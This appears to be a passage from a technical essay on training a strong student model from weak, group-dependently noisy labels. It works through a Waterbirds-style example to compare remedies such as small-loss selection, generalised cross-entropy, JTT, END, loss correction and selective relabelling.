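Many people stop training early, when agreement with held-out weak labels peaks. This is reasonable under symmetric flips, because the more accurate of two models also agrees more with the weak labels. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) finds that an error-free validation set is unnecessary in many typical settings. But with labeller B's labels, the same rule would select a model that follows the background (96.6% agreement) over one that follows the bird (94.6%). In Burns and colleagues' language experiments, stopping based on true labels gave a PGR about 10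 percentage points higher than stopping based on weak labels.

Using true labels to decide when to stop training would hide damage in this test that would occur in real use, where those labels don't exist. It may not even help when errors are concentrated in one group. In *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2023) studied data in which most labels are wrong in at least one subclass, much like labeller B's minority group, and found that networks memorised the wrong labels early in training.

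The effect of early stopping also depends on the network. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports that large, deep image networks did best after fitting every training label, even with many unpredictable labels. The safest approach is to train for the number of steps planned for real use and record the whole curve.

If nobody knows which feature misled the supervisor, we can't measure accuracy by group, but we can still count repeated mistakes. Wei and colleagues also offer a way to look for the groups. They sorted the pictures of each true class into five clusters by their representation in a trained network and compared the labelling errors between clusters. The differences were far too large to be chance, so the human errors depended on the picture as well as its class. But a cluster can easily be too coarse to reveal a group. Suppose labeller B's 250 landbirds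 on water fell into a cluster with 750 landbirds on land. The cluster's error rate would be 19%, which looks harmless for a student that votes, although 70% of the landbirds on water are mislabelled.

*Small minority samples.* The margins in the audit table also apply to the student's scores. With 50 minority examples and accuracies near 70%, the difference between two students has a margin of about 18 points if each is tested on different examples. Scoring both students on the same examples usually reduces that margin. Worst-group accuracy is also biased downwards in small samples. If a student's true accuracy is 70% in each of four groups and the test has 50 examples from each, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 63%.

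## Choosing a correction

Suppose an audit has revealed labeller B's pattern of errors, and the student has learned the background rule from B's labels. That rule contradicts 340 of the 10,000 weak labels, of which 150 are correct labels in the minority group and 190 are wrong labels in the majority group. The student has a high loss on exactly these examples, and the two main types of correction treat them in opposite ways.

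Methods for noisy labels reduce the influence of high-loss examples because they assume the labels are wrong. Methods for group robustness assume that these examples belong to minority groups, and give them more influence. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) points out that the two assumptions conflict. For labeller B, the first assumption holds for 56% of the high-loss labels and the second for the other 44%.

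### Discarding or discounting high-loss labels

*Small-loss selection* trains a student for a while and then keeps only the examples with a low loss. In one version, Co-teaching, two networks train side by side and each selects the low-loss examples for the other. The result depends on which rule the student has learned:

| | Labeller A, student uses the bird | Labeller B, student uses the background |
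|---|---|---|
| High-loss labels discarded | 540 | 340 |
| Wrong labels among them | 540 | 190 |
| Wrong labels left | 0 | 350 |
| Accuracy of the remaining labels | 100% | 96.4% |
| Accuracy of the remaining minority labels | 100% | 0% |

Selection raises the accuracy of labeller B's labels from 94.6% to 96.4%. But every remaining label matches the background rule, so the training data no longer contain anything that could correct the student.

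If the student still relied on the bird when examples were selected, its high-loss examples would be B's 540 errors, and discarding them would leave only correct labels. Selection therefore tends to reinforce whatever rule the student has learned by then. The ridge-regression student relied mainly on the bird after training on 1,000 of B's labels and mainly on the background after 10,000, so selecting with a student trained on a small sample could work much better than selecting with the final one.

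*Generalised cross-entropy* discounts high-loss labels instead of discarding them. If p is the probability that the student gives to the weak label, ordinary cross-entropy is −ln p, and the generalised version is

(1 − p^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1

The gradient of generalized cross-entropy is p^q times that of ordinary cross-entropy, where p is the probability the student gives to the label. With q = 0.7, a label with a probability of 1% has only 4% of its usual influence. If the student gives that probability to each of the 340 labels that contradict the background rule, together they have about as much influence as 14 labels at full weight. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy.

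*Just Train Twice* describes a group method, Learning from Failure, that uses the same loss to deliberately bias a model. The model concentrates on easy examples and does badly on the minority group, which helps identify that group for a second model. So a loss meant to protect a student from random errors can also strengthen its reliance on a spurious feature.

The confidence loss from OpenAI's experiments mixes the weak label with the student's own answer:

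(1 − α) · cross-entropy with the weak label + α · cross-entropy with the student's own answer

When α is 0.5 and the student is 99% sure of what the background suggests, a contradicting label pulls the output about half as hard as it would in ordinary training. This loss raised PGR to about 0.8 on OpenAI's language tasks, but Burns and colleagues warn that none of their methods worked consistently across settings. The loss helps if the student is right where it disagrees with its supervisor, but a student that has learned the background rule contradicts 150 correct minority labels.

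### Raising the weight of high-loss labels

Just Train Twice (JTT) is the simplest group method. It trains a first model, collects the training examples that this model misclassifies, and trains a second model on data in which those examples appear several times. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains its two models together and gives each example the weight

biased model's loss / (biased model's loss + second model's loss)

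If the second model gives the label a probability of 50%, the weight is 0.87 when the biased model gives the label 1% and 0.014 when it gives the label 99%.

If a method gives the 340 contradicted labels a weight of w and all others a weight of 1, the bird rule matches labels with a total weight of 9,310 + 150w, while the background rule still matches 9,660. The bird rule matches more weight when w exceeds 350/150, or about 2.3. But the 190 wrong majority labels also gain weight, and a rule that always predicts the opposite of the background matches all 340 contradicted labels.

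| Weight w | Bird rule | Background rule | Opposite of the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,460 | 9,660 | 340 |
| 3 | 9,760 | 9,660 | 1,020 |
| 10 | 10,810 | 9,660 | 3,400 |
| 50 | 16,810 | 9,660 | 17,000 |

The weight therefore has to be above the ratio of wrong to correct labels in the minority group and below the ratio of correct to wrong labels in the majority group (9,310/190 = 49). A suitable weight exists only if the two flip rates add up to less than 1. The same limits apply to a student that takes a vote within each combination of bird and background.

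Group DRO needs to know each example's group, but a wrong weak label puts the example in the wrong group. A landbird on water that B labels a waterbird is grouped with the ordinary waterbirds on water. The apparent minority group consists of the same 340 examples, so knowing every background does not reveal the 350 wrong minority labels. More precise group inference has the same problem. Han and Zou nearly match the results obtained with true group labels, but they form each group from the given class label and an inferred background.

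### Group methods under label noise

Oh and colleagues tested several of these methods on Waterbirds and CelebA after flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of the training labels at random. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, clean | 10% noise | 20% noise | CelebA, clean | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% |
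| Generalised cross-entropy | 67.4% | 66.5% | 65.1% | 50.2% | 52.4% | 52.2% |
| LfF | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% |
| JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% |
| SSA | 88.7% | 87.2% | 80.3% | 89.9% | 73.5% | 67.4% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% |

With clean labels, JTT did far better than ordinary training, but it did far worse at 20% noise. The upper limit on the weight, which falls as noise rises, may explain this. Under symmetric noise with flip rate ρ, the limit is (1 − ρ)/ρ, which is 9 at 10% noise, 4 at 20% and 2.3 at 30%. At 20% noise, JTT's average accuracy on Waterbirds was 13.5%, much lower than guessing would give. A student that had learned to predict the opposite of what the background suggests would have similarly low accuracy.

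Generalised cross-entropy, by contrast, improved average accuracy more than worst-group accuracy. On CelebA with 30% noise, it raised average accuracy from 85.8% to 92.0% and worst-group accuracy from 48.5% to 52.6%.

Oh and colleagues propose END, which gives extra weight to examples that a first model is uncertain about, regardless of their labels. They prove for a simple linear model that wrong labels are more common among high-loss examples than in the data as a whole, but not among the most uncertain examples. Real networks are often overconfident and can memorise wrong labels, so the first model needs a noise-resistant loss, a penalty on overconfidence and an average over many snapshots of its weights. On Waterbirds with 30% label noise, up to 30% of the examples END selected belonged to the minority group, compared with 5% of all examples.

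This success would not carry over to labeller B. The uncertain examples are probably those where bird and background conflict, and 70% of B's labels on them are wrong. Weighting all 500 minority examples by 5 would increase the background rule's lead from 200 to 1,000. A method that handles random errors well can therefore do harm once the minority flip rate exceeds one half.

SSA (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Spread Spurious Attribute*) trains a model to predict the spurious feature from a small set of examples with known groups, then applies group DRO. With group labels for 0.6% to 1.5% of the examples, depending on the data set, it performed about as well as group DRO with all the group labels. Nam and colleagues also note that JTT and LfF depend heavily on their settings, which are tuned on group-labelled examples. So even a method that trains without group labels may need some to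 find a weight between the two limits.

Errors in the group labels can weaken upweighting and downsampling. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, prove for a simple model that both methods lose their advantage over ordinary training as the error rate of the background labels approaches 50%. If 5% of the examples belong to the minority and 10% of the backgrounds are mislabelled, 14% of the examples will appear to be in the minority, but about two-thirds of these will really belong to the majority. By their formula, balancing the apparent groups would then produce a true minority share of about 16% instead of 50%. Their analysis assumes that the class labels are correct.

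*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) handles symmetric noise by spreading labels between nearest neighbours. When the representation separates the backgrounds, this amounts to the local vote that reduced accuracy on the minority group from labeller B's 30% to 0%.

A trusted set of examples looks more promising. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small group-labelled set to weight the other examples. In experiments that added label noise to those other examples, almost all the mislabelled minority examples received a weight close to zero, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly with up to 40% of the labels corrupted. The method can distinguish B's 150 correct minority labels from the 350 wrong ones because the trusted set shows which labels lead to good predictions.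 The experiments did not cover a minority group in which most labels are wrong, so they are only indirect evidence that the method would work for labeller B.

### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues designed a remedy for weak-to-strong training. After training the student on weak labels as usual, they keep the fraction of examples on which it is most confident and retrain it on those with generalised cross-entropy. They tested two settings. In each, either the supervisor's labelled data or the student's unlabelled data had the original low minority share, and the other set was balanced.

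Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons, each involving one pair of models in one setting. The three exceptions all involved the MAE model and an unbalanced supervisor. Worst-group accuracy improved by a mean of 21.1% on Waterbirds, 3.8% on BFFHQ and 7.7% on BG-COCO. These are relative changes, so a rise from 50% to about 60.6% is a 21.1% improvement. The Waterbirds figure averages a 32.2% improvement with an unbalanced supervisor and a 10.1% improvement with a balanced one.

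The confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group, so the method discards most of the minority examples, which group methods try to emphasise. It still helps because an unbalanced supervisor's minority labels can do more harm than good. In the earlier example, half of labeller B's 10,000 pictures were minority examples, and the background rule led by 2,000 labels. If retraining kept 6,000 of those pictures and only 300 of them were minority examples, the lead would fall to 120.

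Small-loss selection compares the student's answer with the weak label, so it removes B's 150 correct minority labels and keeps the 350 wrong ones. Confidence-based selection uses only the student's confidence, so it removes all 500 minority labels if the student is unsure wherever bird and background conflict. The bird and background rules then match the remaining labels equally well, and which one the student learns depends on its own preference. Generalised cross-entropy can meanwhile give less weight to the 190 majority errors, where a confident student's answer differs from the label.

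Liu and colleagues give this explanation in terms of the minority share. They also suggest that confident examples show all the relevant features clearly, which keeps the student from relying too much on one of them. The second explanation seems less convincing, because pictures in which bird and background agree cannot teach a student to prefer the bird.

They also measured how many points of worst-group accuracy the method lost without each of its two parts:

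| Data set | Unbalanced supervisor: without selection | Unbalanced supervisor: without generalised cross-entropy | Balanced supervisor: without selection | Balanced supervisor: without generalised cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 8.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| BFFHQ | 3.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| BG-COCO | 5.4 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 3.8 |

Burns and colleagues tried generalised cross-entropy on their weak labels in 2023 and found no improvement over ordinary cross-entropy. This is fairly easy to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' results. With an unbalanced supervisor, generalised cross-entropy added only 0.5 to 1.0 points to their average accuracy, and most of the benefit came from selection. The two studies also used different tasks and models.

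The confidence loss did better on Waterbirds than expected from the count of high-loss labels. With an unbalanced supervisor, its mean relative improvement in worst-group accuracy was about 29%, 3.4 percentage points below that of Liu and colleagues' method. The students had probably not adopted the background rule completely, so their confident answers were often right where the supervisor was wrong. The count for labeller B applies to a student that has already fully learned the labeller's errors.

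Liu and colleagues never tested this remedy with both minority shares unbalanced, which is the most likely situation when the labelled and unlabelled data come from the same source. They also chose the fraction of examples and the value of q by grid search, with part of the balanced test data available for validation. Someone who has only weak labels can't tune the method that way. If a student is already confident in the label the background suggests for minority pictures, selection will keep those pictures and their wrong labels.

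### Replacing weak labels with true ones

Correcting a wrong minority label adds one match for the bird rule and removes one from the background rule. Labeller B's labels give the background rule 200 more matches than the bird rule, so correcting 101 minority errors puts the bird rule ahead. Correcting a majority error adds one match for each rule and leaves the difference unchanged.

The cost depends on how one chooses the pictures to relabel:

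| Pictures relabelled | Share that are minority errors | Expected number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.5% | about 2,900 |
| Uncertain examples, 30% of them from the minority group | 21% | about 480 |
| Minority examples only | 70% | about 145 |
| Examples whose weak label contradicts the background | 0% | no number is enough |

The 30% in the second row comes from Oh and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, and we assume that B's flip rate is the same among uncertain minority examples as among the rest. The last row is zero because all of B's minority errors match the background, as they did in the audit.

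Finding minority pictures requires some information about the bird. For example, a second model that relies on different features could suggest candidates for a person to check.

A few true labels can have more effect if they get extra weight. Relabelling 50 typical minority pictures leaves 450, on which the background rule leads by 180. If each of the 50 true labels has a weight of 4, together they contribute 200 to the bird rule, putting it ahead by 20. But a large network might memorise the 50 heavily weighted pictures, so it's important to check the result on other minority examples.

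A narrow lead for the bird rule may not be enough either. A student that learns the background more easily needs a larger lead or more data, as in the description-length calculation. A student that votes within each combination of bird and background needs at least 51 corrections among the landbirds on water and 51 among the waterbirds on land. Correcting all 350 minority errors would give the bird rule a lead of 500.

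### Correcting for known error rates

An audit can also help without relabelling. Wang, Liu and Levy replace the ordinary loss with one whose average over the label errors equals the loss on the true labels. This requires the error rates for each true class within each group. If the groups are the two backgrounds, labeller B has the group-dependent noise they describe. On water it mislabels 2% of waterbirds and 70% of landbirds, and on land the rates are reversed.

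The standard correction for two classes then gives these losses for pictures on water:

- for a "landbird" label: 3.5 · loss(landbird) − 2.5 · loss(waterbird)
- for a "waterbird" label: 1.07 · loss(waterbird) − 0.07 · loss(landbird)

For a true landbird on water, 30% of the labels are "landbird" and 70% are "waterbird". Averaging the two lines in those proportions gives exactly loss(landbird), the loss on the true label.

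Switching from the opposite answer to the one on the label changes the corrected loss by 6 units if the label contradicts the background and by 1.14 otherwise. The correction therefore in effect gives labels that contradict the background 5.25 times the weight of the others, which is between the limits of 2.3 and 49. This offers a principled way to choose the weight for a group method.

The estimated error rates don't have to be very precise. If the audit put B's minority flip rate at 57% instead of 70%, the weight would be about 3.4, still enough to put the bird rule ahead. But the correction treats errors within each class and background as random, so a student could still learn any pattern in those errors. The subtracted terms, unlike a plain weight of 5.25, are also risky with a large network, because the loss on a wrong class has no upper limit and the network may increase it without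 learning anything useful.

Fairness constraints can sometimes correct biased labels even when the error rates are unknown. One such constraint, *equal opportunity*, requires the classifier to recognise the same share of positive examples in each group. Blum and Stangl (2020) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that, when labels are biased against one group, training with this constraint recovers the most accurate classifier under a range of conditions.

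Suppose a labeller calls 70% of waterbirds on land "landbird" and makes no other mistakes. The rule that best fits its labels predicts "waterbird" only when the bird is a waterbird and the background is water. This rule matches 9,925 labels, compared with 9,825 for the bird rule. But it recognises all the labelled waterbirds on water and none of those on land, so the constraint excludes it. The bird rule satisfies the constraint because it recognises all the labelled waterbirds on both backgrounds.

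The constraint fails for labeller B because B makes mistakes in both directions. The bird rule agrees with B on 96.4% of the water pictures B calls waterbirds but only 44.1% of the land pictures B calls waterbirds, so the constraint would exclude the bird rule, which is correct. More generally, Wang, Liu and Levy found that fairness constraints that ignore group-dependent label errors can reduce both accuracy and fairness. Demographic parity between backgrounds would also exclude the correct rule, since a perfect classifier calls 95% of the water pictures and 5% of the land pictures waterbirds.

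### What true labels have to settle

True labels cost money, so it helps to know which decisions require them. Li and Cai separate two decisions: whether training on the weak labels improves on using the supervisor directly, and how to weight several supervisors. For the linear students in the projection argument, both depend only on a few averages that involve the true label.

For the first decision, asking about many combinations of supervisors may take no more true labels than asking about one. In Li and Cai's simulations, when the questions were duplicates, about 100 to 110 true labels were enough to answer between 2 and 256 of them with a 10% chance of any mistake. Independent questions took more labels, from 175 for 2 questions to 749 for 256.

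For the second decision, the expected loss from choosing imperfect weights is at most about v²(m − 1)/n, where m is the number of supervisors, n is the number of true labels, and v² is a bound on the mean squared value of the true labels. With five supervisors, 400 true labels and v² = 1, the bound is about 0.01. It does not depend on the number of student features, which may be in the thousands. Learning the task from true labels alone would require estimating many more quantities than choosing the weights does.

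Weak labels eventually stop being worth using. In Li and Cai's Gaussian model, the advantage of choosing among weakly trained students ends at roughly

n ≈ σ² (d − k) / R

Here σ² is the noise in the true labels, d is the effective number of directions a student would have to learn from them, k is the number of independent differences between the candidate students, and R is the excess risk of the best mixture of those students. With σ² = 1, d = 100, k = 4 and R = 0.1, the limit is about 960 true labels. Someone who has several thousand might do better by training on those alone.

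These results concern average squared error on the data's own mix of examples, so a choice that is nearly optimal on average could still be bad for the minority group. They also require the same linear learner throughout, so they apply more directly to relabelling than to methods that reweight the examples.

### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

| Diagnosis | Suitable remedy | What to avoid |
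|---|---|---|
| Similar flip rates below one half in both groups | Enough data, with small-loss selection or generalised cross-entropy if the student memorises errors | Large weights on high-loss labels |
| Student's features can't express the supervisor's mistakes | Ordinary training on frozen features | Fine-tuning that could add the spurious feature |
| Minority flip rate below one half, but the student still relies on the spurious feature | Extra weight on uncertain examples, as in END | Discarding minority examples |
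| Minority flip rate above one half, few majority errors, known spurious feature | A weight between the two limits, or true labels for minority examples | Small-loss selection |
| Unbalanced supervisor and balanced unlabelled data | Retraining on confident examples | Adding more minority examples with weak labels |
| Minority flip rate above one half, unknown spurious feature | True labels for uncertain examples, or a small trusted set to guide the weights | Any method tuned on agreement with weak labels |
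| Flip rates in the two groups add up to 1 or more | True labels for the minority group, without its weak labels | Reweighting of any kind |

Small-loss selection and the confidence loss work best early, before the student has learned to rely on the background. A student that already relies on it should be restarted from its pretrained weights, because further training on labels filtered by its own predictions is likely to preserve the mistake.

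If the audit leaves the diagnosis uncertain, true labels for minority examples are the safest data to collect. They help estimate the minority flip rate, and adding them to the training data makes its labels follow the core feature more closely. Some can also be kept out of training and used as a validation set for choosing a weight or a stopping point.
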